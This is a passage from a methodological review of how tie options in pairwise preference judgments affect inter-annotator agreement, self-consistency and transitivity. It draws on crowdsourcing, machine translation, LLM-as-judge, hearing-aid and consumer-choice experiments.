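They agree on 50 preferences and 20 ties, or 70% of pairs. If each divides their preferences evenly between the first and second item, chance agreement is

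P_e = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.3

Kappa is (0.7 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3) = 0.57. No two people with these tie rates and evenly divided preferences could have a higher kappa, because Dan must state a preference on at least 30 of the pairs that Carla marks as ties.

Without the tie button, Carla and Dan still agree on the 50 pairs where both had a preference. We assume they agree on 75% of the 30 pairs that only Carla had tied, because Dan has a preference and Carla often leans the same way. We also assume they agree on half of the 20 pairs that both had tied.

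| Answers in the weak format | Pairs | Agreements in the weak format | Agreements under forced choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both prefer the same item | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Only Carla declares a tie | 30 | 0 | 22.5 |
| Both declare a tie | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 70 | 82.5 |

Agreement rises to 82.5% and kappa to 0.65, so Carla and Dan are now more consistent by both measures. However, they now name opposite winners in 17.5% of pairs, which they never did before.

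The result depends on how often Carla's faint leanings match Dan's preferences. If Carla and Dan agree on fewer than about 62% of the pairs that only Carla had tied, forced choice gives the lower kappa. If Carla tosses a coin for all of them, overall agreement is 75% and kappa is 0.50.

It depends even more on the difference between their thresholds. If Carla had Dan's threshold and tied the same 20 pairs, they would agree perfectly in the weak format. Forced choice would then lower their agreement to 90% and kappa to 0.80. So forced choice can appear to help or harm depending on how similarly people use the tie button, even if they never differ on which item is better.

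Real annotators may have the same problem. Zhao and colleagues found that experts who declared more ties agreed less with the group's consensus, and they suggest that too many ties hide real differences in quality. But some of the lower agreement may come from these experts using a different threshold for calling a tie than the others did.

### Reporting ties

When one annotator declares a tie and the other states a preference, researchers have to decide whether to count that as a disagreement. The decision can greatly change the result. In *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (2025), two AI models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, judged AI-written job interviews and declared ties in 32% and 17% of comparisons, respectively. For one pair of interview generators, the two judges gave the same answer 30.5% of the time. When the researchers counted any tie as agreement,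 the figure rose to 86.5%. But judges choosing at random among the three answers would reach 78% by the same rule, because they would name opposite winners only two times in nine.

A common compromise is to give half credit when one annotator reports a tie and the other a preference, but this can cause confusion. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts rank reports from AI research systems, with ties allowed, and converted the rankings into pairwise judgments. The experts agreed on 55.0% of pairs. According to the paper, this rises to 82.9% if a tie against a preference earns half credit. But half credit cannot raise the figure above 77.5%, even if every disagreement involved a tie. The 82.9% figure would fit full credit, with a tie against a preference in 27.9% of pairs and opposite winners in 17.1%. In that case, half credit would give only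 69%.

Readers can work out much more when a paper reports how many pairs of votes are behind each agreement percentage. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports these counts for MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions for AI models. Fifty-eight people, mostly graduate students, compared the models' answers. On the first part of the questions, 63% of 721 pairs of votes agreed. Excluding ties left 479 pairs, of which 81% agreed. On the second part, agreement was 67% with ties and 82% without.

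These numbers are enough to reconstruct roughly what happened on the first part. People named the same winner in 388 comparisons (81% of 479) and opposite winners in 91. Since they agreed in about 454 comparisons overall (63% of 721), some 66 must have been shared ties. In the other 176, one person declared a tie and the other stated a preference. The same votes can produce at least five agreement rates:

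| Treatment of ties | Agreement | Random answers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tie against a preference is a disagreement | 63% | 33% | 0.44 |
| A tie against a preference earns half credit | 75% | 56% | 0.44 |
| Any tie counts as agreement | 87% | 78% | 0.43 |
| A coin toss settles every tie | 71% | 50% | 0.41 |
| Only comparisons without ties count | 81% | 50% | 0.62 |

The third column shows the agreement expected if annotators answered at random, using every available answer equally often, and the last column applies the kappa formula to that baseline. After this correction, the first four treatments give almost the same result, although their raw percentages differ by up to 24 points. The last treatment, directional agreement, gives a different result because it excludes the one-third of comparisons in which at least one person saw no clear winner, and these are probably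 the hardest.

Directional agreement therefore poorly predicts agreement under forced choice. If the annotators had settled their ties at random, they would have agreed 71% of the time, not 81%. They might have agreed more often if they shared slight preferences, but the weak format did not record these.

The most useful figures to publish are each annotator's tie rate and the number of judgment pairs with the same winner, opposite winners, two ties, or one tie and one preference. Readers can use these to calculate agreement with and without ties, as well as directional agreement. A paper that reports only directional agreement should at least state how many comparisons it left out.

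Zheng and colleagues compared three AI judges with people on votes from Chatbot Arena. When neither the judge nor the person declared a tie, GPT-4 agreed with people 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties included, the rates were 64%, 53% and 54%. The researchers had shown the judges each pair of answers in both orders and recorded a tie whenever a judge's choice changed. In a separate test with very similar answers, Claude and GPT-3.5 changed their choices more often than GPT-4. On the Arena votes, about half of their comparisons with people contained no tie, compared with 63% for GPT-4. Excluding ties makes the three judges look almost equally reliable because it leaves out the cases in which a judge's choice depended on the order.

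## Do annotators agree with each other more when ties are allowed?

In the most direct comparison of the two formats, annotators agreed with each other less when they could declare ties. Hui and Berberich measured a Fleiss' kappa of 0.498 for strict judgments and 0.253 for weak ones. But annotators who could declare ties rarely contradicted each other about which item was better, and mostly disagreed about whether the difference was large enough to report.

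### The Hui and Berberich experiment

The experiment used 12 search queries from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations in which trained judges grade documents for relevance. For each query, Hui and Berberich picked 12 documents, four graded "non-relevant", four "relevant" and four "highly relevant". That makes 66 pairs per query and 792 in all. At least three workers on the crowdsourcing platform CrowdFlower judged each pair in each format. Workers first had to pass a quiz, and the platform could ban anyone whose accuracy on later test questions fell below 70%.

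| | Strict | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments | 2,760 | 2,931 |
| Average judgments per worker | 55 | 20 |
| Answers | 51% A, 49% B | 30% A, 31% B, 39% tie |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.498 | 0.253 |
| Average time per pair, with reading | 34.2 seconds | 32.4 seconds |
| Average time to answer after reading | 1.79 seconds | 2.07 seconds |

The difference in kappa is consistent enough across the 12 queries that it is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.005). Kappa already corrects for the larger number of options in weak judgments, which Hui and Berberich suggest as a possible reason for their lower agreement. Based on how often workers gave each answer, the kappas correspond to raw agreement of about 75% in the strict format and 51% in the weak one.

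The tie button made little difference to speed. Workers answered about 0.3 seconds faster without it, but this could be chance (p = 0.10), and the total time per pair did not differ significantly either. The answer timer started only when a worker clicked to reveal the options, so any thinking they did while reading counted as reading time.

The two formats probably also had different workers. Based on the averages in the table, about 50 workers made the strict judgments and 146 made the weak ones. Workers in a smaller group who each judge more pairs may agree more for reasons unrelated to ties, such as practice.

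### Where the workers disagreed

To find out why workers agreed less when ties were allowed, Hui and Berberich merged the three answers into two in every possible way and recalculated kappa. Counting ties as "A is better" gave 0.247, and counting them as "B is better" gave 0.266, so neither change mattered much. When they merged the two preferences and compared only ties with non-ties, kappa dropped to 0.073, which means workers agreed on which pairs were ties only slightly more than expected by chance.

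This is why Hui and Berberich concluded that the decision threshold varies between judges. They add that a tie button complicates the task, because judges have to decide whether the difference is large enough before deciding which document is better.

The paper does not report how two workers' answers to the same pair compared, but this can also be estimated from the published kappas and answer rates.

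| Two workers' answers to the same pair | Weak format | Strict format |
|---|---|---|
| Same winner | 29% to 34% | 75% |
| Opposite winners | 5% to 9% | 25% |
| Both declare a tie | 17% | not possible |
| One declares a tie, the other a preference | 44% | not possible |

The estimates are given as ranges because the published kappas are slightly inconsistent with each other. Fleiss' kappa for three answers should be a weighted average of the three merged kappas, which is about 0.19, but the published value is 0.253. One end of each range uses only the merged kappas, and the other uses the overall kappa.

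By either calculation, workers contradicted each other much less often when they could declare a tie. When two workers both stated a preference, they chose the same document between 76% and 86% of the time, compared with 75% under forced choice. The comparison is somewhat biased toward the weak format, since workers could avoid the hardest pairs by declaring a tie.

If the workers in the weak format had settled their ties by tossing a coin, they would have agreed on 60% to 64% of pairs, with a kappa between 0.20 and 0.28. That is about the same kappa as they had with ties and about half the kappa of the strict format. Random tie-breaking therefore doesn't explain the higher agreement in the strict format. The workers who had to choose may have shared slight preferences or tie-breaking habits, or they may have been a more like-minded group.

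### Agreement with the experts

Hui and Berberich also checked the workers' answers against the TREC grades. They combined the votes on each pair into a single answer by majority, and used the workers' accuracy on test questions to settle split votes. They inferred the experts' preference from the grades, and counted the experts' answer as a tie if both documents had the same grade, as in 216 of the 792 pairs.

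Workers' judgments matched the experts' on 59.1% of pairs in the strict format and 61% in the weak format. Kappa was also slightly higher in the weak format, at 0.419 compared with 0.358. But a strict judgment can never match an expert's tie, so even perfect workers could not have scored above 73% in the strict format.

To remove this handicap, Hui and Berberich assumed that the experts had hidden preferences on the 216 tied pairs, and that the workers would have matched half of them. This raised agreement in the strict format to 74%, with a kappa of 0.530. When they assumed a match on 80% of the tied pairs, agreement rose to 81%. They compared the 74% with the weak format's 61% and concluded that allowing ties significantly degrades the quality of crowd judgments.

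This comparison adjusts only the strict format. It counts half of the experts' ties as agreements for the strict judgments, while the weak judgments still have to match those ties exactly and count as disagreements when workers declare a tie and the experts do not. Tossing a coin for every tie, whether it came from the workers or the experts, treats the formats more evenly. The strict judgments would then agree with the experts on 73% of pairs and the weak judgments on 70%, which shrinks the advantage of forced choice from 13 percentage points to about 3. (The strict figure is slightly below 74% because Hui and Berberich applied their assumption to randomly chosen pairs.)

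The 576 pairs with different expert grades show where the rest of the gap came from:

| Workers' majority answer | Strict | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Same document as the experts | 81% | 62% |
| Tie | not possible | 31% |
| The other document | 19% | 7% |

With a tie button, workers missed many differences that the experts had seen, but they chose the wrong document much less often. When they stated a preference, it matched the experts' 90% of the time. Whether allowing ties is better than forcing a choice depends on whether a wrong preference is more harmful than a missed one.

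Hui and Berberich also found around 20 documents that the expert TREC judges seemed to have graded wrongly. For the query "view my internet history", for example, the judges had graded a page about the history of the internet as highly relevant.

### Are the combined judgments transitive?

The majority answers also allowed Hui and Berberich to test transitivity. Twelve documents make 220 triples, so there were 2,640 triples in each format.

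| Triples | Number | Transitive |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2,640 | 96% |
| Weak, no ties | 566 | 98% |
| Weak, one tie | 1,296 | 90% |
| Weak, two or three ties | 778 | 32% |
| Weak, all | 2,640 | 75% |

Only 32% of triples with two or more ties were transitive, so Hui and Berberich warn researchers not to infer ties from other ties. That rate is still better than chance, since only about 18% would have been transitive if workers had answered at random with the same tie rate.

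Hui and Berberich did not correct the 96% and 75% figures for chance, but their counts are detailed enough to make that correction with Amidei's formula and to apply the semiorder test.

| Test | Triples that pass | Random answers | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, no circles | 96% | 75% | 0.85 |
| Weak, ties must be transitive | 75% | 48% | 0.51 |
| Weak, any semiorder | 95% | 70% | 0.82 |

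Of the 668 weak triples that failed the original test, 530 had two ties and one preference. If these count as consistent, the gap between the formats almost disappears. The random rates in the table assume that people press all three buttons equally often. Using the actual tie rate of 39% instead changes the two weak scores only slightly, to 0.54 and 0.81.

The semiorder test probably makes the weak judgments look better than they are. If the documents were spread evenly in quality and all workers shared one fixed threshold, a tie rate of 39% would produce two ties and a preference in about 10% of triples, but the actual share was 20%. This comparison is rough because the documents were not spread evenly, but it suggests that many of these triples came from noise or from workers with different thresholds.

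These scores don't measure a single person's consistency, because each answer combines several workers' votes. Majority voting also hides individual mistakes, and it works less well with a tie button, since three votes can split three ways. A stricter test would check whether all 12 documents for a query fit into one semiorder. That test requires the individual judgments, which Hui and Berberich published.

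### Does training help?

The people in this experiment were anonymous workers who earned less than two cents per pair. Trained judges may handle a tie button better.

In *Here or There*, Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008) had six Microsoft employees experienced in judging web pages compare search results for 51 queries. The researchers left out an "equal" button so that assessors could not avoid hard decisions, but they included a "Bad" button for pages that were irrelevant, spam or broken, so the format was not purely strict. Two assessors gave the same answer 74.5% of the time, a kappa of about 0.55.

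Kazai, Yilmaz and colleagues (2013), in *User intent and assessor disagreement in web search evaluation*, allowed ties and collected judgments from trained judges and crowd workers. Hui and Berberich cite kappas from this study of 0.54 for the trained judges and 0.24 for the crowd workers.

| | Strict | Weak |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judges | 0.55 (Carterette and colleagues) | 0.54 (Kazai and colleagues) |
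| Crowd workers | 0.50 (Hui and Berberich) | 0.25 (Hui and Berberich), 0.24 (Kazai and colleagues) |

Taken at face value, the figures show that allowing ties halves agreement among crowd workers but doesn't reduce it among trained judges. Trained judges may have a more similar idea of how large a difference has to be before it counts. But only the two crowd figures from Hui and Berberich come from the same experiment. The other studies used different queries, documents and judges, any of which could have changed kappa.

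Some evidence also suggests that experienced judges do not automatically share a threshold. Carterette and colleagues tried a second version in which assessors could call a page "better" or "definitely better". When one assessor considered a page definitely better, another favored the same page 81% to 87% of the time but called it definitely better only 13% to 25% of the time. The crowd workers with a tie button similarly agreed fairly well on the direction of a difference but poorly on its size.

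In the original study, assessors sometimes had to choose between pages with identical content at different web addresses, which the team expected to cause some disagreement. The researchers added a "duplicates" button in a follow-up study and reported consistent results. That button is much narrower than a tie option, since two different pages can be equally good.

Carterette and colleagues also compared their strict judgments with preferences inferred from grades, and the result again depended on an assumption about ties. When a coin toss decided between pages with the same grade, assessors agreed on about 66% of inferred preferences, compared with 75% to 77% of strict judgments. Agreement was significantly higher for strict judgments if assessors were assumed to agree on no more than about 70% of ties, and significantly higher for inferred preferences if they were assumed to agree on more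 than 80%.

The assessors' strict judgments were transitive in over 99% of triples, and in at least 98% for each assessor. The procedure may have raised these rates a little, because the page an assessor had just preferred stayed on screen for the next comparison.

Later search researchers kept using forced choice to get clearer distinctions. Yang, Moffat and Turpin (2018), in *Pairwise Crowd Judgments*, combined it with other kinds of judgment to reduce ties and make crowd judgments more consistent. Clarke and colleagues also prohibited ties, and told workers to break them by choosing the passage with the least extraneous information. A shared rule should increase agreement even among people who have no preference. The agreement then partly reflects the instructions, which is fine if the researchers value concise answers.

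### Machine translation campaigns

The largest collections of human judgments with ties come from machine translation. In the yearly evaluations of the Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation (WMT), annotators ranked up to five translations of a sentence from best to worst, with ties allowed. Each ranking of five translations gives ten pairwise judgments.

The organizers of the 2010 WMT campaign reported an average kappa of about 0.49. In *A Grain of Salt for the WMT Manual Evaluation*, Bojar, Ercegovčević and colleagues (2011) objected that the organizers had assumed random annotators would declare a tie a third of the time. Someone who gives each translation one of five ranks at random would tie only a fifth of the pairs, and the actual annotators tied 16.8%. With the actual tie rate, agreement by chance rises from 33% to 37%, and kappa falls to 0.45. The ranked translations also included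 human references, which were usually easy to recognize as the best. Without them, kappa falls to 0.40.

The correction is small, but Bojar and colleagues point out that it matters more when comparing individual annotators, who differ in how often they declare ties.

The 2016 campaign used the actual tie rates. Across 12 language pairs, raw agreement ranged from 51% to 70% and kappa from 0.24 to 0.48, and about 21% of all comparisons were ties. Annotators tended to agree more where they declared fewer ties. English to Finnish and German to English had the fewest ties, about 9% each, and the highest kappas, 0.48 and 0.47. The correlation between tie rate and kappa is −0.74 over all 12 pairs, but only −0.31 without those two.

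This does not show that ties reduce agreement, because annotators will both declare more ties and disagree more often if the competing translation systems are similar in quality. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found a similar pattern in tie rates for AI models on Chatbot Arena, with a median of 11.4% for pairs of models but 21.1% for closely matched pairs.

A small experiment by Bojar and colleagues is more informative because six people judged the same 63 sentences. They compared the output of two English-to-Czech translation systems, CU-Bojar and CU-Tecto, without knowing which was which. They could prefer one translation or call them "both fine" or "both wrong". One person used the two tie labels for 65% of the sentences, while two others used them for 17%. All six chose the same label for only 24% of the sentences.

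Two of the six were the main authors of the systems. They gave the same label to 35 sentences, or 56%, with a kappa of 0.39. Combining "both fine" and "both wrong" into a single tie, their answers compare as follows:

| Answers | Sentences |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 22 |
| Opposite winners | 2 |
| Both declare a tie | 17 |
| One declares a tie, the other a preference | 22 |

The two annotators chose the same winner for 22 of the 24 sentences on which both had a preference. The developer of CU-Tecto was pickier and often rejected both translations when the developer of CU-Bojar preferred one.

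Yet each annotator preferred their own system overall, CU-Tecto's author by 18 sentences to 11 and CU-Bojar's author by 23 to 18. Two annotators can therefore prefer different systems overall while almost never contradicting each other on individual pairs, because they declare ties on different sentences.

How ties are scored can also change which system wins. The official 2010 score was the share of comparisons that a system won or tied. By this measure, CU-Bojar beat a commercial system called PC-Trans, 65.6% to 62.1%. When only wins were counted, it lost, 45.0% to 49.4%, because it had more ties. Bojar and colleagues recommend leaving ties out and dividing wins by wins plus losses, which puts both systems at about 57%.

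### Recent studies

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to vary only the tie option and measure how well annotators agree. The closest studies either count ties in different ways after collecting the judgments or change several parts of the task at once.

*ReFigBench* (2026) tests how well AI systems can rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides. Its automated judge agreed with people on 72.4% of the comparisons in which the person stated a preference. When ties were included as a third answer, agreement was between 51% and 53%, and kappa was between 0.25 and 0.28. These results hardly changed whether the judge declared a tie for score differences of up to 0, 2 or 5 points, so a wider threshold did not make its ties match people's.

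These figures resemble the 75% and 51% agreement among Hui and Berberich's workers, but they have a different cause. Everyone in *ReFigBench* had a tie option, and the figures differ only in whether the researchers counted the ties, so they cannot show how those people would have answered under forced choice.

Zhao and colleagues had experts compare Chinese paintings, with ties allowed, and each expert's ranking correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92. When experts graded the paintings one at a time, the correlations were lower, at 0.71 to 0.87. This suggests that comparing items can produce more agreement than grading them, even when ties are allowed, but the study did not test forced choice.

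In *SAM Audio* (2025), a study of an AI model that isolates sounds in recordings, evaluators rated two outputs and then answered a preference question meant to break ties. They agreed with each other more than evaluators who only gave ratings or only compared pairs. But they also spent about two minutes on each item, while a comparison alone took one, so the extra agreement may have come from paying closer attention rather than from having to choose.

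## Is one person more consistent when free not to choose?

Crowd workers agreed with each other less when they could declare ties, but individuals seem to contradict themselves somewhat less when they don't have to choose. The evidence for this second effect is weaker than it first appears, because the largest effect comes from experiments in which people could postpone a decision, which is different from declaring a tie. People who skip choices also have fewer chances to contradict themselves.

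### Hearing-aid settings

In *Paired-Comparison Hearing Aid Preferences*, Punch, Rakerd and Amlani (2001) tried both formats on the same people. Fifteen listeners with normal hearing heard speech against background noise through nine settings, which boosted or cut low and high frequencies by different amounts. They compared all 36 possible pairs of settings. In one version they had to say which setting made the speech easier to understand, and in the other they could also answer "no preference". They did this on two days at least two weeks apart.

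Listeners tended to have the same favorite setting whether or not they could answer "no preference", and they repeated their judgments well in both formats. However, their favorite, which is what matters for fitting a hearing aid, was significantly more reliable when they could answer "no preference". Amlani (2003), in *Paired-Comparison Preferences for Polar Directivity Patterns in Different Listening Environments*, adds that overall reliability was similar and only the reliability of the top choices differed. One possible reason is that a single guess hardly changes a ranking of nine settings but can decide which of two similarly liked settings comes first.

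Amlani tested the two formats again with 36 listeners, 24 of whom had hearing loss. The listeners compared nine recordings, made with three types of microphone in three rooms, and went through all the pairs twice in each format. They used the "no preference" answer in 17% to 23% of trials. The correlation between their first and second rankings, where 1 means identical, was 0.97 to 1.00 under forced choice and 0.97 to 0.98 with the extra answer. With nine recordings, 0.98 corresponds to two adjacent recordings swapping places, so consistency had almost no room to improve.

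Amlani concluded that the extra answer has no substantial advantage when the differences are easy to hear. We can also learn little about individuals from his figures, because he calculated each correlation from the combined rankings of 12 listeners. Different listeners' guesses largely cancel out when their rankings are combined, so the combined ranking can be stable even if each person often changes their mind.

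### The headset experiments

In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) measured each participant's consistency separately. Participants at the University of St Andrews chose among five headsets with similar prices but different strengths, such as a wireless one with a little-known brand name. Everyone saw all 26 possible menus of two to five headsets. One group had to pick a headset from each menu, while the other could answer "I'm not choosing now".

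People's choices affected what they could win. At the end, the researchers drew one menu at random for each person, reminded them of their answer and asked for a final choice. One person in four won the headset they chose, plus £7 or £8. The researchers deducted a fee from this money if the winner had deferred on that menu (£1 in the first experiment, £0.50 in the second), or a larger fee if the winner changed an earlier choice (£4 and £6). About a third of the people who could defer did so at least once, and those people deferred on nearly half of their menus.

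The simplest sign of inconsistency is a choice reversal. Someone picks headset X from a menu that also contains Y, then picks Y from another menu that also contains X. No strict ranking of the headsets can explain both choices.

The Houtman-Maks index measures how serious the inconsistency is by counting the fewest choices a researcher would have to delete for one ranking to fit the rest. Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Z to X and Z to Y when choosing from pairs, but picks Y from a menu of all three. Deleting that last choice leaves the ranking Z, X, Y, so the index is 1.

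Participants also filled in a questionnaire about how hard they find it to make decisions, and the researchers compared the most and least indecisive thirds. The table combines both experiments, with 282 people. The figures for the middle third can be calculated from the others.

| | Had to choose | Could defer |
|---|---|---|
| People | 128 | 154 |
| Made no inconsistent choice | 57% | 71% |
| Average Houtman-Maks index | 0.88 | 0.65 |
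| No inconsistent choice, least indecisive third | 70% | 72% |
| No inconsistent choice, middle third | 56% | 63% |
| No inconsistent choice, most indecisive third | 47% | 78% |

The overall gap of 14 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.018), although neither experiment was conclusive alone (p = 0.075 and p = 0.17). Both groups were much more consistent than people choosing at random, whose average index would be about 11 under forced choice and 9 with deferral.

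Nearly all of the gap came from indecisive people, who contradicted themselves much more often when they had to choose. Forced choice made no difference to decisive people. The pattern fits Luce and Raiffa's old suggestion, quoted by Costa-Gomes and colleagues, that intransitive choices often arise when people force themselves to choose between things they cannot compare.

People answered the questionnaire at the end of the session, so those who had just struggled through 26 forced choices may have described themselves as more indecisive because of it. A slightly larger share of the forced group fell in the most indecisive third, 38% compared with 32%.

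### Do fewer choices explain the gap?

People who defer make fewer choices that could contradict each other. Someone who defers on every menu is perfectly consistent but reveals nothing about their preferences.

Costa-Gomes and colleagues corrected for this by simulating people who chose at random from the same menus each participant had answered, and subtracting the share of simulated people who were consistent. Under forced choice this share is practically zero, since a random chooser would be consistent across all 26 menus less than once in two billion attempts. With deferral it averages 9.8%. The corrected scores are 0.57 for forced choice and 0.61 for free choice, so the gap shrinks from 14 points to 4.

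This correction arguably penalizes the free group too much. Even if all its members had been perfectly consistent, it would have scored only 0.90, while a perfectly consistent forced group would have scored 1. The kappa formula avoids this problem and gives 0.57 and 0.68, a gap of 11 points.

Neither correction quite answers the objection, because real participants did not choose at random. They made occasional slips, so answering fewer menus gave them fewer chances to be inconsistent. If everyone had the same chance of a slip on each menu, a rate of 2.1% would leave 57% of people consistent after 26 menus. After 14 menus, about as many as the typical deferring participant answered, 74% would be consistent. Since only a third of the free group deferred, its overall figure would rise to about 63%. By this estimate, fewer choices account for 6 of the 14 points and leave 8 unexplained. The estimate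 is rough, because some people slip more than others and a slip can go unnoticed when there are fewer other choices to contradict it.

| Method | Had to choose | Could defer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 57% | 71% | 14 points |
| Subtract the random rate | 57% | 61% | 4 points |
| Kappa formula | 57% | 68% | 11 points |
| Same slip rate, fewer menus | 63% expected | 71% | 8 points |

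With groups of this size, the standard error of the gap is about 6 points, so none of the three corrected gaps is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The result for indecisive people is harder to explain this way. Many of them probably skipped no menus, but even if all of them had skipped 12, the same calculation would raise their consistency only from 47% to 67%, well short of the 78% observed.

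The exclusions in *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022) do not seem to have produced the effect. Costa-Gomes and colleagues recruited 374 people and dropped 92: 29 who failed a quiz on the instructions, five who seemed to choose at random, and 58 who deferred when a menu contained only one headset, which made no sense because deferring cost money. All 58 came from the free group in the first experiment. When the supplement put back everyone except those who failed the quiz, the figures were 56% under forced choice and 72% with deferral, a slightly larger gap. But people who deferred on one-headset menus may also have deferred often elsewhere, in which case including them would make the problem of fewer choices worse.

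Practice also narrowed the gap. In the forced group, the odds of an inconsistent choice fell by about 5% with each new menu, while the free group did not improve significantly. Leaving out everyone's first five choices reduced the uncorrected gap from 14 points to 8. Forced choice might therefore stop affecting annotators who judge hundreds of pairs, but they may benefit less from practice than these participants did, because annotators usually see new texts or images each time. The participants saw the same five headsets repeatedly, so they had time to work out what they thought of them.

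### Pairs of lotteries

A third experiment, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues ran in Alicante, was closer to preference annotation because it used only pairs. Participants saw 15 pairs drawn from six lotteries, which all paid €20 on average but differed in their prizes and odds. The experiment tested whether a participant's choices ever formed a cycle, such as choosing A over B, B over C and C over A.

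| Group | People | No circles |
|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 100 | 21% |
| Could defer | 150 | 27% |
| Could defer and did | 55 | 38% |
| Could defer but never did | 95 | 20% |

The difference between the two main groups is not significant (p = 0.37). Random choices among six items avoid circles only 2.2% of the time, so people in both groups had real preferences. Most still contradicted themselves at least once.

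The people who deferred were more consistent than everyone else. Costa-Gomes and colleagues warn against attributing this to the format, because these people decided for themselves whether to defer and also made fewer choices. Those who could have deferred but never did were almost exactly as consistent as people who had to choose.

The lottery result makes it less certain that the headset findings apply to annotators. In the first headset experiment, the researchers found only weak evidence of circles among the ten menus with two headsets, so they designed a separate test with pairs. The odds of an inconsistent choice were 60% higher on menus of three headsets and 74% higher on menus of four than on pairs. The researchers point out that larger menus offer more ways to be inconsistent, but annotators in either format compare only two items at a time.

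Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, also found more inconsistent preferences when they forced people to choose. Dohmen and Gerasimou (2024), in *Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility*, list three studies in which free choices were more consistent: Nielsen and Rigotti's, the headset study and an experiment by Gerasimou. Gerasimou also worked on the headset study, so the three studies are not fully independent.

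### Deferring is different from declaring a tie

Deferring leaves the question unanswered, unlike declaring a tie. People may defer because they cannot compare two headsets, or because they want more time or information. In the first headset experiment, participants knew they could try the headsets before their final choice, so paying £1 to wait could be sensible.

Declaring a tie and deferring also have opposite effects on measured consistency, because declaring a tie adds an answer that may fail the test, while deferring removes one. For example, someone who declares two ties and one preference among three items fails the usual transitivity test. If they defer on the two tied pairs instead, only the preference remains, and there is no other answer for it to contradict.

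The headset results are therefore better evidence for a "skip" button than for a tie button. In the first experiment, Costa-Gomes and colleagues asked people whether their choices between two headsets reflected a preference or a random pick between equally good ones, but left those answers out of the main analysis because people had no strict incentive to report indifference. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) instead let people show indifference by choosing several items from the same menu.

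### Transitivity with an "equal" answer

In *Transitivity Violations Undermine Rating Scales in Motivation Research*, Tyumeneva and Vergeles (2021) tested a tie option. They asked university students which of two reasons for studying was more important, such as interest in learning, getting a diploma or meeting friends. In the first study, 250 students had to choose one of the two reasons. In the second, 94 other students could also answer "Equally important", but were told to do so only when they really could not decide. Each student judged 27 pairs, which the researchers combined into 27 triples with one reason of each type.

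| | Two answers | With "equally important" |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 250 | 94 |
| Average share of intransitive triples | 5% | 4% |
| Students with no intransitive triples | about 60% | about 60% |
| Intransitive triples if answers were random | 25% | 33% |
| Consistency corrected for chance | 0.80 | 0.88 |

The last two rows were calculated by applying the kappa formula to the published figures. The 33% is based on the assumption that random answers include ties as often as the students' answers did, about 10% of the time. After this correction, the students with the extra answer were somewhat more consistent, even though two ties and a preference counted as a failure. But the two groups were different people, and the second was much smaller and almost three years older on average, so the format may not have caused the difference.

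Tyumeneva and Vergeles drew a more pessimistic conclusion. They expected that if violations came from reasons of similar importance, a tie option would reduce them, but the rate barely changed. Among students with at least one violation, those who declared more ties also tended to have more violations (correlation 0.74). The researchers suggest that the tie option moved the difficulty from choosing between "more" and "less" to choosing between "more" and "equal".

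A steady decision threshold would also produce some of this correlation. Students who used the tie option declared six ties on average. If the items were evenly spaced, a student who tied six of 27 pairs using the same threshold every time would fail about 3.5% of triples without making any mistakes.

Nobody seems to have measured transitivity in both formats with the same people. Tyumeneva and Vergeles measured it with different people for each format. Punch and colleagues gave each listener both formats, as did Amlani, but these studies measured how consistently listeners repeated their preferences.

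### When does changing an answer count as inconsistency?

A circle in someone's answers does not prove that their preferences are circular. Suppose a person has a 60% chance of choosing A over B each time they compare the two, and the same chance of choosing B over C and A over C. Their most frequent choices rank the items A, B, C. Yet if they judge each pair once, their answers form a circle 24% of the time, almost as often as random answers do (25%).

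Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015), in a commentary on *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences*, criticize an index of intransitivity that isn't based on a model of how a person's choices vary between occasions. They reclassified the participants of an earlier experiment with two established tests. One checks whether a person's most frequent choices are transitive. The other checks whether the choices could come from someone who always has a ranking in mind, but not always the same one. Regenwetter and Davis-Stober (2012), in *Behavioral variability of choices versus structural inconsistency of preferences*, found that people's choices fit models based on rankings that allow ties. They recommend developing such models further instead of new theories of intransitive preference. This suggests that much apparent inconsistency is variation between occasions, though it doesn't show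 whether a tie option would reduce the inconsistency.

Some of that variation may come from indifference. Dohmen and Gerasimou showed 308 people 15 menus of lotteries five times each and let them defer choosing for a small expected cost. For about a quarter of the participants, a single ranking that allowed ties could explain all 75 decisions. About half of these people were indifferent between at least two lotteries. They would have failed a consistency test that allowed only strict preferences.

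The participants also became more consistent with repetition, even without feedback. The share whose choices fit a strict ranking nearly doubled between the first and last rounds, to 57.5%. This kind of learning therefore also occurs when people are free not to choose.

Researchers sometimes record reversals as ties. In *Detection, Speech Recognition, Loudness, and Preference Outcomes*, listeners compared two hearing-device programs twice, in opposite orders, and could say they had no preference. If they chose one program the first time and the other the second, the researchers recorded "no preference". This is reasonable for a listener who was guessing, but it would also hide a habit of always choosing the first program heard, or always the second, which produces the same reversal.

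Taken far enough, this approach can explain away any contradiction. Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that treating every inconsistency as indifference "would probably make indifference all-pervasive" (quoted in Dohmen and Gerasimou). A tie the annotator declares is better evidence of indifference than one a researcher infers from a reversal.

### Why self-consistency and agreement can move in opposite directions

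When ties are allowed, a person can be self-consistent as long as their threshold for calling a tie stays the same. To agree with someone else, they also need a similar threshold. Allowing ties can therefore make each annotator more consistent while reducing agreement between annotators.

For example, two annotators, Carla and Dan, judge the same 100 pairs. Carla ties 50 pairs, Dan ties 20 of those 50, and they never name opposite winners. Suppose each would repeat their own answers exactly if they judged the pairs again with a tie button.

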